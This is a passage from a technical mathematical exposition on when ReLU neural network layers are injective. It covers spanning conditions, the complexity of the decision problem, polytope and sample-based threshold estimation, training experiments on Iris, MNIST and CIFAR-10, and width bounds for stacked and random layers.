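The corrected condition avoids both faults because it requires the active weight vectors to span the whole input space and counts a neuron at its threshold as active. Bruna and colleagues probably intended the first requirement, since their argument for the 2n minimum depends on it. If that requirement is added and no weight vector is zero, the two criteria agree on the whole space, because every input lies inside a region with an admissible set or on the edge of one, and the neurons that are active inside a region are also active on its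 edge. Puthawala and colleagues also found that the original criterion's accompanying estimate of how stable the inverse is was too optimistic.

In *Globally injective and bijective neural operators* (2023), Furuya, Puthawala and colleagues extended the criterion to layers whose inputs are functions instead of lists of numbers, and kept the biases in the condition. The condition is so restrictive for these layers that they also studied other activations, such as leaky ReLU.

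For a single input, a computer can quickly find the active neurons and test whether their weight vectors span the space. Covering every input this way means going through all the regions, and their number can grow exponentially. Puthawala and colleagues left open whether there is a faster way.

Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that deciding whether a layer is injective is *coNP-complete*. If a layer is not injective, there is always a short proof of this that a computer can check quickly, consisting of a region and its list of active neurons. But unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide every case in time polynomial in the size of the layer, even if no neuron has more than two nonzero weights. Froese and colleagues use the faulty shortcut to set the biases aside, but this does not affect their hardness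 result, which already holds for layers without biases.

They also found an algorithm that is practical when there are few inputs. It searches for a region where the active weight vectors don't span the space, by guessing one active neuron at a time. For a layer with n inputs, it tries at most n + 1 neurons at each step. Each guess adds a weight vector outside the span of the earlier ones, so the search is at most n guesses deep. This gives at most about (n + 1)^n cases, each of which takes polynomial time. That bound is 64 for three inputs, but about 26 billion for ten. For a layer with hundreds of inputs, it is much easier to build in pairs of opposite weight vectors than to check arbitrary weights afterwards.

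### An image generator with paired filters

Puthawala and colleagues tested paired weights in a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains one network to generate images and a second to distinguish them from real ones. The first is trained to produce images that the second classifies as real. Their generator turned a code of 256 random numbers into a 64 × 64-pixel colour image. Three of its layers applied a convolution followed by ReLU. A convolution applies the same small sets of weights, called *filters*, across the whole image. Each of these three layers produced twice as many numbers as it received.

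These layers therefore had exactly the minimum width, and with ordinary filters they would be injective only if training produced filters in exactly opposite pairs. In the injective version, half the filters had weights C and the other half had weights −s²C. Training could adjust both C and s, but the filters stayed in opposite pairs because −s² is negative whenever s is not zero. Such a layer is injective if s is not zero and the layer formed by C would be injective without ReLU.

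The researchers trained both versions on two sets of face photographs, CelebA and FFHQ, and trained a further network to recover the code from the generated image. They scored the recovery by fitting a normal distribution to the recovered codes and computing its squared Wasserstein distance from the distribution of the original codes, which is zero if the two match. They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images, and with the inception score. A lower FID and a higher inception score indicate better images.

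| Photographs | Generator | Distance between code distributions | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Paired filters | 18.59 | 39.33 | 2.24 |
| CelebA | Ordinary filters | 33.85 | 50.56 | 2.22 |
| FFHQ | Paired filters | 9.87 | 61.22 | 2.56 |
| FFHQ | Ordinary filters | 19.63 | 47.23 | 2.57 |

With paired filters, the distance between the distributions of recovered and original codes fell by 45% on CelebA and by half on FFHQ. This is indirect evidence that the paired generator is easier to invert, because the distance compares the codes as a group. A network that returned the wrong code for every image could still score well if those codes were distributed like the originals.

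The two generators also differed in ways other than injectivity. The ordinary one had biases in these layers, while the paired one did not, and pairing roughly halves the number of independently trainable weights. Either difference might have affected the results.

Puthawala and colleagues describe the image quality of the two generators as comparable, which fits the inception scores but not the FID. The FID improved by 22% on CelebA and worsened by 30% on FFHQ, and both changes are many times larger than the reported uncertainties, which are all below 1. Paired filters can be trained to produce images of faces, but on FFHQ the easier inversion came with worse images.

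## A layer on a ball: how low the thresholds must be

To be injective on all inputs, a layer needs at least 2n neurons and suitable weights, whatever its thresholds are. On a ball, n neurons can be enough if their thresholds are low enough. But the lower the thresholds are, the fewer numbers ReLU sets to zero, and the closer the layer comes to an affine map. An engineer who wants an injective layer that is still nonlinear therefore needs to know how high the thresholds can be.

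### The range of useful thresholds

Assume every weight vector has length 1. Its inner product with an input x is then at least −‖x‖. So on a ball of radius r, a neuron with threshold −r is active at every input. If all thresholds are −r and the weight vectors span the input space, the spanning condition holds on the whole ball. Haider and colleagues noted in 2023 that this choice of thresholds works for any frame.

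With exactly n neurons, no threshold above −r works. Fewer than n vectors can't span n dimensions, so all n neurons must be active at every input, including −r·w_i, whose inner product with w_i is −r.

But at a threshold of −r, ReLU changes nothing on the ball, so the layer is affine there. If every layer behaved like this, the network could compute only affine functions. Extra neurons are useful because they allow higher thresholds.

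At least n neurons need thresholds of zero or below, because the ball contains the zero input. If all thresholds are zero, the layer is invertible on even a tiny ball around the origin only if it is invertible on the whole space, so restricting inputs to a ball helps only if some thresholds are negative.

If thresholds work on a ball around the origin, adding ⟨c, w_i⟩ to the i-th threshold makes them work on a ball of the same radius around c. Engineers often subtract the mean from their data before training, which moves the centre to the origin and makes this correction unnecessary.

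### The largest domain for given thresholds

Each neuron is active on a half-space, the set of inputs with ⟨x, w_i⟩ ≥ α_i. Now take n neurons whose weight vectors span the input space. Such a set of n vectors is called a *basis*. Wherever all n of these neurons are active, the spanning condition holds. Haider and colleagues showed in 2024 that the largest domain on which it holds is the union of these regions over all the bases J that the weight vectors contain:

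K* = ⋃_J {x : ⟨x, w_i⟩ ≥ α_i for every i in J}.

No input outside K* satisfies the condition, because any set of active weight vectors that spans the space contains a basis.

The largest ball around the origin that fits into K* extends to the nearest points outside K*. In the three-neuron layer with a common negative threshold t, those points lie at the tips of the one-neuron wedges, at a distance of −2t from the origin. At t = −0.4, the largest disc around the origin on which the layer is injective therefore has radius 0.8.

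K* is usually not convex, so a layer can have collisions on K* even though the condition holds there, as the three-neuron layer does at t = 0. A layer cannot have collisions on a ball inside K*.

The formula is simple, but it takes far too long to evaluate for large layers. With 30 inputs and 60 neurons, there are about 10^17 sets of 30 neurons to consider.

### The highest common threshold

We can also fix the domain and ask for the highest threshold t that all neurons can share. At an input x, every neuron in a basis J is active if t is no higher than the smallest of their inner products with x. The best basis for x is the one for which this smallest value is largest. The common threshold must then suit the worst input in the domain K:

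t_max = inf_{x in K} max_J min_{i in J} ⟨x, w_i⟩.

Here inf is the greatest lower bound, which on a ball is the minimum. Haider and colleagues prove that the spanning condition holds for a common threshold t exactly when t ≤ t_max.

If every set of n weight vectors spans the space, the best basis at each input consists of the n neurons with the largest inner products. The formula then gives the minimum, over all inputs, of the n-th largest inner product. In the three-neuron layer, this is the second-largest inner product, which reaches its minimum of −1/2 at the input w_1.

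Haider and colleagues also state a theorem that each neuron has a maximum threshold, and that the spanning condition holds exactly when no neuron's threshold exceeds its maximum. But the three-neuron layer has no such maximums on the unit disc, because one neuron can have a higher threshold if the others have lower ones.

The theorem assumes that every input has a single best basis. This assumption fails on a ball around the origin whenever there are more than n neurons, because all inner products are zero at the zero input, so every basis ties.

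### How hard an exact check is

To prove that deciding injectivity on the whole space is coNP-complete, Froese and colleagues turned directed graphs into layers. Each layer's inputs are the heights of its graph's nodes, except for one node whose height is fixed at zero. Each arrow becomes a neuron that outputs the drop in height along the arrow, or zero if the arrow points uphill.

The active neurons then correspond to the arrows that don't point uphill. Their weight vectors span the input space exactly when these arrows, ignoring direction, connect all the nodes. So the layer has a collision exactly when, for some choice of heights, deleting the uphill arrows disconnects the graph. Deciding whether such heights exist is NP-hard.

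The smallest case is a graph with two nodes and an arrow in each direction. It gives the layer (ReLU(t), ReLU(−t)), which is injective. With only one arrow, the layer is ReLU(t), which isn't injective.

The same construction shows that no algorithm can decide injectivity for every layer in time less than exponential in m + n, provided the *exponential time hypothesis* is true. This is the widely used conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time exponential in the number of its variables.

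Froese and colleagues propose a search algorithm for layers with few inputs. It relies on Helly's theorem, which implies that if a collection of half-spaces covers a cone, some n + 1 of them already cover it. At least one of the n + 1 corresponding neurons must be active at the input the algorithm is searching for, so the algorithm can skip the other neurons at that step.

Testing whether a layer is injective on a ball is no easier in the worst case than testing it on the whole space. The layers built from graphs have zero thresholds, so they are injective on a ball around the origin exactly when they are injective on the whole space. A fast exact test for balls would therefore solve the graph problem. Unless P = NP, any fast method must sometimes give no answer or a wrong one, and Haider and colleagues offer one method of each kind.

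### Polytope bias estimation

In 2023, Haider and colleagues introduced *polytope bias estimation*, which calculates thresholds that guarantee the layer can be inverted. For the unit ball, it works as follows.

1. Divide each weight vector by its length and form the *convex hull* of the resulting points, the smallest convex set that contains them all. This is a polytope whose corners are the weight vectors.
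2. List its *facets*, the flat pieces that make up its surface. A polygon's facets are its edges, and a three-dimensional polytope's facets are polygons.
3. Turn each facet into a cone by drawing rays from the origin through all its points. If the origin is inside the polytope, the cones cover the whole space.
4. For each neuron, take all the facets that have its weight vector as a corner. Its threshold is the smallest inner product between its weight vector and any input in the unit ball that lies in one of their cones.

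These thresholds work because, for every input in the ball, the active neurons' weight vectors span the space. Each input lies in the cone of some facet, and step 4 ensures that all the neurons at that facet's corners are active. If those neurons' weight vectors didn't span the space, they would all lie in some hyperplane through the origin, and so would the facet. But a facet's hyperplane can't pass through the origin when the origin is inside the polytope.

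Step 4 has a shortcut. Every input in a cone is a sum of the facet's corners with non-negative coefficients. If w_i has no negative inner product with any corner of its facets, it has none with any input in their cones either, so the smallest value is zero, at the origin. Otherwise, a computer has to minimise ⟨x, w_i⟩ over all inputs of the form

x = d_1 v_1 + … + d_k v_k, with every d_j ≥ 0 and ‖x‖ ≤ 1,

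where v_1, …, v_k are the corners of one facet. The lowest result over the neuron's facets is its threshold. Haider and colleagues call this minimisation a linear program. Strictly speaking, the limit on the length of x is quadratic, but the problem is still convex and standard software solves it efficiently.

For a ball of radius r or weight vectors of other lengths, we can rescale the thresholds as we did for the three-neuron layer. The 2023 paper mistakenly uses 1/r instead of r. It also has the correction for the weights the wrong way round, which the 2024 paper fixes.

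Haider and colleagues also use the facets to recover inputs. They compute one inverse matrix per facet in advance. Given an output, they look for a facet whose neurons are all active, add the thresholds back to those entries and apply the facet's matrix.

### The tetrahedron and the icosahedron

The smallest three-dimensional example has four neurons, whose weight vectors are the corners of a regular tetrahedron:

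w_1 = (1, 1, 1)/√3, w_2 = (1, −1, −1)/√3, w_3 = (−1, 1, −1)/√3, w_4 = (−1, −1, 1)/√3.

Any two of them have an inner product of −1/3. The threshold must be lower than this, because the cone of a facet contains inputs further from w_1 than the corners are. For the triangle, the corresponding value, −1/2, was the correct threshold.

In the facet with corners w_1, w_2 and w_3, the midpoint of the edge between w_2 and w_3 is (0, 0, −1/√3). Its inner product with w_1 is also −1/3, but its length is only 0.577. The cone also contains (0, 0, −1), which points in the same direction and has length 1. Its inner product with w_1 is −1/√3, or about −0.577, the lowest value in the cone. By symmetry, polytope bias estimation gives −1/√3 for all four neurons.

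The table shows two inputs that collide at the higher threshold but not at the lower one.

| Input | Output at −1/3 | Output at −1/√3 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1, −0.9) | (0, 0.853, 0.853, 0) | (0.173, 1.097, 1.097, 0) |
| (−0.1, −0.1, −0.9) | (0, 0.853, 0.853, 0) | (0, 1.097, 1.097, 0.173) |

For this layer, −1/√3 is also the highest common threshold on the unit ball. Any three of the weight vectors span the space, but two don't, so at least three neurons must be active. The threshold therefore can't exceed the second-smallest inner product at any input. Suppose that inner product is −a at some input, with a > 0. The two smallest inner products are then at most −a, and because all four add up to zero, the other two add up to at least 2a. The sum of the four squares is therefore at least 4a². For this frame the sum is 4‖x‖²/3, which is at most 4/3, so a is at most 1/√3. At the input (0, 0,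 −1), a equals 1/√3.

For n + 1 evenly spread weight vectors in n dimensions, the same calculation gives a highest common threshold of −√((n − 1)/(2n)). This is −0.5 in the plane and −0.577 in three dimensions, and it stays above −0.708 for any n. A layer with only n neurons needs a threshold of −1, so adding one neuron allows a much higher threshold if the weight vectors are evenly spread.

The icosahedron has 12 corners and 20 triangular facets. Neighbouring corners have an inner product of about 0.447, so all inner products within a facet are positive, and the shortcut gives every neuron a threshold of zero. With zero thresholds, a layer that is injective on a ball is injective on the whole space, so this layer is injective for all inputs. This agrees with the earlier result on paired weights, because the 12 corners form six opposite pairs and three suitable pairs are enough.

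The centre of the ball is the only reason these thresholds can't be positive. If all inputs have length 1, as they might after normalisation, the icosahedron layer is injective at any common threshold below 0.447.

### Where the estimate falls short

The method fails if all the weight vectors lie on one side of a hyperplane through the origin. For example, the convex hull of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2 doesn't contain the origin, and no cone contains the input (−1, −1)/√2. Such a layer can still be injective on the ball, since thresholds of −1 always work, but the method can't find better ones. Haider and colleagues suggest adding a neuron whose weight vector points in the opposite direction to the sum of the others, which puts the origin inside the convex hull.

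Even when the method works, its thresholds are often lower than they need to be. For example, the eight corners of a cube form four opposite pairs, so a layer with these corners as weight vectors is injective on the whole space at zero thresholds. But the method requires all four neurons of a square facet to be active, although three would be enough. Diagonally opposite corners of a facet have an inner product of −1/3, so the method sets all thresholds to −1/3.

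With random weight vectors, every facet has exactly n corners with probability one, so this problem disappears. Another remains, because some facets are much larger than others. Consider the weight vectors

(1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1/2, −√3/2).

The method gives thresholds of −0.5, −0.866 and −0.866. The third comes from the input (0, 1), which lies in the cone between the second and third weight vectors. But the first two neurons are both active at that input, so the third isn't needed there. Raising the third neuron's threshold to −0.5 still leaves at least two neurons active everywhere in the disc. Haider and colleagues expect the method to work best when the weight vectors are spread evenly, and prove that it gives the highest thresholds on the sphere for sufficiently regular polytopes.

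The number of facets is a practical limit. If the weight vectors are the n coordinate directions and their opposites, each choice of signs gives a facet, so there are 2^n facets, which is more than a billion for 30 inputs.

### Estimating thresholds from samples

The 2024 paper adds a method that doesn't need the polytope. The method assumes that any n weight vectors span the space, and starts with infinitely high thresholds. For each sample input, it finds the n neurons whose weight vectors have the largest inner products with the input and lowers their thresholds just enough to make them active.

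For the three-neuron layer, suppose the first sample is (0.6, 0.8). The inner products are 0.8, −0.92 and 0.12, so neurons 1 and 3 get thresholds of 0.8 and 0.12. If the next sample is (−0.28, 0.96), the inner products are 0.96, −0.24 and −0.72. Neuron 1 is already active, and neuron 2 gets a threshold of −0.24. Further samples can only lower the thresholds, so they end up too high if there are too few samples.

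At the end, the spanning condition holds at every sample. To extend it to the whole domain, Haider and colleagues subtract from each threshold the *covering radius* ρ, the greatest distance from any point of the domain to its nearest sample. Moving an input by at most ρ changes its inner product with a vector of length 1 by at most ρ, so a neuron that is active at a sample will, with its threshold lowered by ρ, be active at every input within ρ of that sample.

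This guarantee is useful only when the layer has few inputs. The covering radius of N random samples on the unit sphere is roughly (log N / N)^(1/n), up to a constant factor. Reducing this expression to 0.1 requires about 9,000 samples for n = 3, but about 7 × 10^31 for n = 30.

With 500,000 samples and n = 30, the expression is still about 0.7. Subtracting 0.7 from thresholds already at zero or negative brings them close to or below −1, and a threshold of −1 works for any spanning weights without sampling. Haider and colleagues subtracted only a twentieth of this amount, about 0.035, in their tests of random layers, and chose that factor by experiment. The resulting thresholds may often be low enough, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

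Eckert (2024), in *Numerical Methods for the Injectivity of ReLU-Layers*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, points out that subtracting the full radius can also lower the thresholds so far that the layer stops being nonlinear on the data. Eckert instead drew samples that resemble the training data, either by adding random noise to training examples or by fitting a smooth probability distribution to them. These samples fill a much smaller region than the ball.

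Eckert compared the methods on layers trained on the standard data sets Iris (four measurements of each flower), MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For each set of estimated thresholds, Eckert counted the test inputs at which at least n neurons were active. Both kinds of data-based sampling beat uniform sampling on all three data sets, but neither gives a guarantee for inputs between the samples or for data of a different kind.

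### Thresholds during training

In a 2023 experiment, Haider and colleagues used polytope bias estimation to follow a small network as it trained on the Iris data. They rescaled the four measurements to mean zero and variance one, which put all inputs in a ball of radius 3.1. The network had one ReLU layer of 10, 20, 60 or 100 neurons and an output layer for the three species. They trained each version for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and averaged the results over ten runs.

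The learned thresholds fell on average at every width, and most in the narrowest layers. The estimated bounds hardly changed, so the share of neurons whose thresholds were at or below their bounds rose most in the narrow layers. The wide layers had the lowest validation loss. Haider and colleagues suggest that training compensates for a lack of injectivity in narrow layers by lowering their thresholds.

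If all of a layer's neurons meet their bounds, the layer is injective, but a smaller share doesn't settle whether it is. For the three-neuron layer on the unit disc, each neuron's bound is −1/2. With thresholds (−1, −1, 5), two of the three neurons meet it, and the layer is injective. With (−1/2, −1/2, −0.4), two also meet it, but only the first neuron is active at (0.05, 0.99), so the layer has collisions.

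The scale of the bounds is also uncertain. The paper says only that the researchers scaled them appropriately. If they used the printed factor of 1/3.1 instead of 3.1, every negative bound was almost ten times too close to zero, which would have inflated the shares. This would have affected wide layers less, because more of their bounds were exactly zero.

Thresholds might fall for other reasons, for example because a narrow layer classifies better when more of its neurons are active. Eckert measured recoverability more directly, by checking whether at least n neurons were active at each test input. If at least n are active and their weight vectors span the space, their outputs determine the input (apart from the rare case of a neuron exactly at its threshold). The share of test inputs that passed this check rose with redundancy, especially between two and three neurons per input dimension,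 but stayed about the same during training. That doesn't support the idea that training pushes layers towards injectivity, although Eckert's networks and training method differed from those of the earlier experiment.

### Forcing a layer to be injective

Eckert also tried two ways to make layers injective during training. One added a penalty to the loss whenever a threshold exceeded its sampled bound. The other set every threshold equal to its bound. The table gives averages over 25 runs on Iris, for layers with two neurons per input.

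| Training method | Test inputs with enough active neurons | Thresholds at or below the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67% | 16% |
| Penalty | 98% | 70% |
| Thresholds set to the bound | 90% | 100% |

With ordinary training, few thresholds met the bound, yet two-thirds of the test inputs had enough active neurons. With every threshold set to the bound, a tenth of the test inputs still had too few, because the bound came from samples rather than the whole domain. Neither method had much effect on accuracy.

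On the larger data sets, Eckert used only the penalty, again with two neurons per input. The MNIST layer took the 784 pixels directly as input. Compared with ordinary training, the penalty raised the share of test images with enough active neurons from 0% to 73%, and accuracy hardly changed. In the CIFAR-10 network, the penalty was applied to a later layer with 256 inputs and 512 neurons. There the share rose from 0% to 100%, but accuracy fell considerably. Eckert suspects a trade-off between injectivity and accuracy that depends on the strength of the penalty. Two networks aren't enough to separate such a trade-off from the effects of differences in the data, the architecture and the layer's position.

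Even with a share of 0%, different images may still have had different outputs, because MNIST images vary in far fewer than 784 directions. Many pixels near the edge, for example, are almost always black.

Eckert then reconstructed the layer inputs by least squares from the positive outputs. The penalty reduced the average distance between the true and reconstructed inputs from 1.63 to 0.79 on MNIST and from 57.87 to 0.006 on CIFAR-10. On Iris the distance fell from 2.02 to 0.84, which is hard to reconcile with the table. If 98% of the inputs were exactly recoverable, the other 2% would need an average error of 42, many times the length of any normalised Iris input. The near-zero error on CIFAR-10 is consistent with the count of active neurons, which was high enough for every test input.

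## A second layer, whose inputs are never negative

If a ReLU layer directly follows another, its inputs lie in the non-negative part of a ball of some radius r. Each coordinate halves the fraction of the ball that this part occupies, so it is a quarter of the disc for two inputs and about a thousandth of the ball for ten. A layer can be injective on this part with fewer neurons or higher thresholds than on the whole ball.

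### Neurons and thresholds

When inputs are never negative, n neurons with thresholds of zero can be enough to recover them. For example, a layer that only applies ReLU to its input leaves such inputs unchanged. On the full ball, n neurons with weight vectors of length 1 need thresholds of −r.

For other layers with n neurons, all n neurons must be active at every input, so each neuron's highest possible threshold is the smallest inner product between its weight vector w_i and an input x. Since x is non-negative, ⟨x, w_i⟩ is smallest when x is zero wherever w_i has a positive entry and has all of its length in the other coordinates. This minimum is −r‖w_i⁻‖, where w_i⁻ is w_i with its positive entries replaced by zeros. A neuron without negative weights can therefore have a threshold of zero, while one with only negative weights has the same limit as when inputs can be negative. A random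 weight vector with many entries and length 1 has about half of its squared length in its negative entries, so its threshold can be about −0.71r instead of −r.

At these thresholds, ReLU changes nothing on the domain, so the layer is affine there. With one extra neuron, the layer can be nonlinear on the domain and still be invertible, even if all thresholds are zero. For example, with two inputs and the weight vectors (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the layer sends (2, 1) to (3, 1, 0) and (1, 2) to (3, 0, 1). The first output is the sum of the coordinates and the second minus the third is their difference, so the outputs determine the input. With n inputs, additional neurons can copy the remaining coordinates, for a total of n + 1 neurons. A layer that must be invertible on the whole space needs at least 2n.

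### Three neurons on a quarter of the disc

For the three-neuron layer with weight vectors 120° apart, the new domain is the quarter of the unit disc where neither coordinate is negative. The inner products are

s_1 = x_2, s_2 = −(√3x_1 + x_2)/2, s_3 = (√3x_1 − x_2)/2.

Since s_1 is never negative here, neuron 1 is always active at a threshold of 0. The smallest value of s_3 is −1/2, at the input (0, 1), so neuron 3 is always active at a threshold of −1/2. The weight vectors of these two neurons span the plane, so their outputs, y_1 and y_3, determine the input, and we can drop neuron 2. We recover the input as x_2 = y_1 and x_1 = (y_1 + 2y_3 − 1)/√3.

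The improvement depends on giving the neurons different thresholds. A common threshold still can't be higher than −1/2, because s_2 and s_3 both equal −1/2 at (0, 1), so any higher threshold would leave only neuron 1 active there.

Without neuron 2, the layer is affine on the quarter disc. Keeping neuron 2 allows the layer to be nonlinear, as it is with thresholds 0, −√3/2 and 0. With these thresholds, neuron 3 is inactive at inputs less than 30° from w_1, but neuron 2 is active at all of them. The layer maps (0, 1) to (1, 0.366, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0, 0.393).

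### The spanning condition is still necessary

The non-negative part of a ball is convex and has an interior, so the spanning condition is both necessary and sufficient on this set. If the condition fails at an input on the boundary, we can first move the input a short distance into the interior, for example towards the point whose coordinates all equal r/(2√n). A small step from there can then reach a different input with the same output.

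The three-neuron layer with a common threshold of −0.4 shows why the move is needed. At (0, 1), only neuron 1 is active, so a small horizontal step would not change the output, but any such step leaves the disc. At (0.02, 0.95), neuron 1 is still the only active neuron, and a small horizontal step stays inside the disc. For example, the inputs (0.01, 0.95) and (0.03, 0.95) both give the output (1.35, 0, 0).

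### Which facets matter

Polytope bias estimation, which calculates safe thresholds from the facets of the weight vectors' convex hull, also has a version for non-negative inputs. Haider and colleagues keep only the facets that contain at least one point without negative coordinates. Neurons at the corners of these facets get the same thresholds as on the full ball, and the other neurons can have any threshold.

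This version also works for some layers that the original method can't handle, because the origin no longer has to be inside the convex hull. Instead, the cones of the kept facets must cover all non-negative inputs, and no kept facet may contain the origin. The weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2 meet these conditions but not the original one, and the method gives them thresholds of zero.

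For the three-neuron layer, however, the method returns −1/2 for every neuron, the same as on the full disc. The edge from w_1 to w_3 crosses the quarter disc. The edge from w_1 to w_2 touches it only at (0, 1), but the method still keeps neuron 2 because of that point. Neuron 1 gets −1/2 instead of 0 because the method reuses the thresholds for the full disc.

Two changes fix this. The first is to minimise the inner products over the quarter disc only, as the more general theorem in the 2024 paper by Haider and colleagues allows. That gives thresholds of 0, −1/2 and −1/2. The second is to keep only the facets that contain a point whose coordinates are all positive. The edge from w_1 to w_2 then drops out, and neuron 2 can have any threshold. The cones of the remaining facets still cover every non-negative input, because each such input is a limit of inputs with only positive coordinates,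 and a finite union of closed cones is closed.

Finding the relevant facets is harder in a large layer. A facet is relevant if one of its corners has no negative entries, but a facet can also cross the domain without having a corner in it. For example, the edge between (−0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) passes through (0.1, 0.1). In high dimensions most relevant facets are probably of this kind, because a random weight vector with 30 entries has about a one-in-a-billion chance of having no negative entries.

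A single facet is easy to check with a linear program, which tests whether some weighted average of the facet's corners has no negative coordinate. Haider and colleagues leave out the requirement on the coordinates in both papers, and without it every facet passes. But there may be far too many facets to check one by one. In 2023, Haider and colleagues suggested starting from facets with non-negative corners and then testing their neighbours, and left an efficient search as an open problem.

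Estimating thresholds from samples avoids the convex hull and adapts easily to this domain, because one can simply draw non-negative samples.

### Where the first layer's outputs lie

To choose thresholds for the second layer, we need the radius r of a ball that contains all of the first layer's outputs. Let B be the smallest upper frame bound of the first layer's weight vectors, so that ‖Wx‖² ≤ B‖x‖² for every x.

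If the first layer's inputs have length at most R, then Wx has length at most R√B. Haider and colleagues give R√B as the radius for the layer's outputs too.

That is correct if no threshold is negative, because subtracting a non-negative threshold and applying ReLU can't increase an entry's absolute value. But subtracting a negative threshold increases the entry. With thresholds of −1/2, the three-neuron layer maps the zero input to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), although Wx is zero. On the unit disc, B = 3/2, so the published radius is √1.5, or about 1.22. The input (0, 1) gives (1.5, 0, 0), whose norm of 1.5 exceeds that radius.

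A safe radius is R√B + ‖α‖. ReLU never makes a vector longer, so

‖f(x)‖ ≤ ‖Wx − α‖ ≤ ‖Wx‖ + ‖α‖ ≤ R√B + ‖α‖.

We can count positive thresholds as zero when computing ‖α‖, since they only reduce the output. For the three-neuron layer, the formula then gives an upper bound of 1.22 + 0.87 = 2.09 on the output's length. The longest output has length 1.5.

Using the published radius can produce a network with collisions. Suppose the second layer has weight vectors (−1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with thresholds −1.225, 0 and 0. All three neurons are active at every non-negative input of length at most 1.225, so the second layer is injective there. But the first layer maps the inputs (0.05, 0.95) and (0.06, 0.95 + 0.01√3) to (1.45, 0, 0.068) and (1.467, 0, 0.068), and the second layer maps both outputs to (0, 0, 0.068). Lowering the second layer's first threshold to −1.5 removes this collision.

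### Injective stacks

If every layer is injective on a domain that contains the previous layer's outputs, the whole network is injective. A decoder can recover the last layer's input, then the input of the layer before it, and so on back to the network's input. Eckert notes that this condition is sufficient for an invertible network but not necessary.

The first layer must be injective, because if it maps two inputs to the same output, all later layers receive the same numbers for both. But a later layer only has to give different outputs for different vectors that the earlier layers can produce, and these vectors usually make up a thin part of the non-negative ball. For example, the three-neuron layer turns a disc into a folded two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space.

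In a small example, the first layer turns a single number t into y = (ReLU(t), ReLU(−t)), and the second computes

(ReLU(y_1 − y_2), ReLU(y_2 − y_1)).

The second layer is not injective on non-negative inputs, since it sends both (1, 1) and (2, 2) to (0, 0). But the first layer never outputs (1, 1) or (2, 2), because at least one of its two outputs is always zero. The second layer leaves every vector the first layer can output unchanged, so the stack is injective.

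Decoding such a stack takes information about both layers. The second layer's output (3, 0) tells us only that y_1 − y_2 = 3. Since the first layer's outputs are never negative and at least one of them is zero, y must be (3, 0). In a larger network, a decoder may have to search many pieces of the earlier layer's range to find one that fits the output. How to characterise the injectivity of stacked layers is a central open question, according to Haider and colleagues.

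### How width grows with depth

With carefully chosen weights, adding layers doesn't require more neurons per layer. A first layer of n opposite pairs has 2n outputs, and every later layer can copy them with 2n neurons.

Random weights are more demanding. Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues (2024) prove in *Injectivity of ReLU networks* that a single layer with independent Gaussian weights and zero thresholds is almost certainly injective if n is large and the layer has more than 7.65n neurons. Applying this bound to one layer after another gives a width of 7.65^L · n at layer L, which is about 448n after three layers. This is far more than necessary, because it requires each layer to work for every possible input. Maillard and colleagues report that Paleka and Clum reduced the sufficient width to

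n(C_1 + C_2 L log L),

where C_1 and C_2 are constants.

The next layer needs fewer active neurons because of the shape of the previous layer's range. If its thresholds are zero, a stack of layers is linear within each region of the input space, so its outputs form flat pieces with at most n dimensions. The difference between points on any two pieces lies in a space of at most 2n dimensions. If the next layer has random weights, 2n active neurons are therefore enough to distinguish the points, however many outputs the previous layer has. For arbitrary inputs, it would need as many active neurons as the previous layer has outputs.

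A rough count explains the factor L log L. L layers of m neurons divide the input space into at most about (em/n)^(nL) regions, where e ≈ 2.718. For each region, the probability that some input in it activates fewer than 2n neurons in the next layer falls exponentially with m. The probability that this happens in any region is therefore small once m is larger than some constant times nL log(m/n), so m must grow roughly like nL log L.

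*Deep ReLU networks* (Stojnic, 2024) gives numerical upper bounds for the same kind of network, again for large n. The bounds start from a sharper single-layer bound of about 6.7n. The table compares them with the widths obtained by applying that single-layer bound repeatedly, all as multiples of n.

| Number of layers | Single-layer bound applied repeatedly | Bound computed by Stojnic |
|---|---|---|
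| 1 | 6.7 | 6.70 |
| 2 | 45 | 8.27 |
| 3 | 301 | 9.49 |
| 4 | 2,015 | 10.12 |

Almost all the expansion happens in the first layer. By these bounds, the fourth layer needs to be only about 7% wider than the third.

A network can also become narrower again without losing injectivity. Puthawala and colleagues showed that a final width of 2n + 1 is enough, using random projections, which multiply a vector by a random matrix to produce one with fewer entries. For example, an injective network with 100 inputs and layers of 1,000 neurons can end with 201 outputs.

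This also follows from the flat pieces. With nonzero thresholds, the pieces need not pass through the origin, so the differences between points on two pieces lie in a space of up to 2n + 1 dimensions instead of 2n. With probability one, a random matrix with 2n + 1 rows sends no nonzero vector in that space to zero. Since there are finitely many pairs, this holds for all of them at once.

The projected numbers can be negative, however. If another ReLU layer follows, its inputs are no longer confined to the non-negative part of a ball. That layer would need at least 4n + 2 neurons to be injective on the whole space. With a projection after every layer, this number stays the same however deep the network is.

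## A layer with random weights: how wide it must be

A layer needs only 2n neurons to be injective on the whole space if its weight vectors are arranged in opposite pairs. But training usually starts from random weights, which don't form such pairs. If the weights are independent draws from the standard normal distribution and all thresholds are zero, a layer with many inputs needs about 6.7n neurons. Researchers used methods from physics to predict this number before Xie proved the formula behind it in October 2026.

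### Counting active neurons

Any n Gaussian weight vectors span the input space with probability one, so the spanning condition reduces to counting active neurons. **The layer is injective exactly when at least n neurons are active at every input.** Because the thresholds are zero, multiplying an input by a positive number doesn't change which neurons are active, so it is enough to check one input in each direction.

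Inputs that put some neurons exactly at their thresholds need no separate check. Xie shows that a small change to such an input can make all of those neurons inactive without affecting the others, so the lowest count always occurs at an input where no neuron is at its threshold.

### The typical input and the worst one

For example, a layer might have n = 1,000 inputs and m = 3,500 neurons. If we choose an input before drawing the weights, each neuron is active at that input with probability 1/2, independently of the others. On average, 1,750 neurons are active, with a standard deviation of about 30. The probability that fewer than 1,000 are active is less than one in 10^140.

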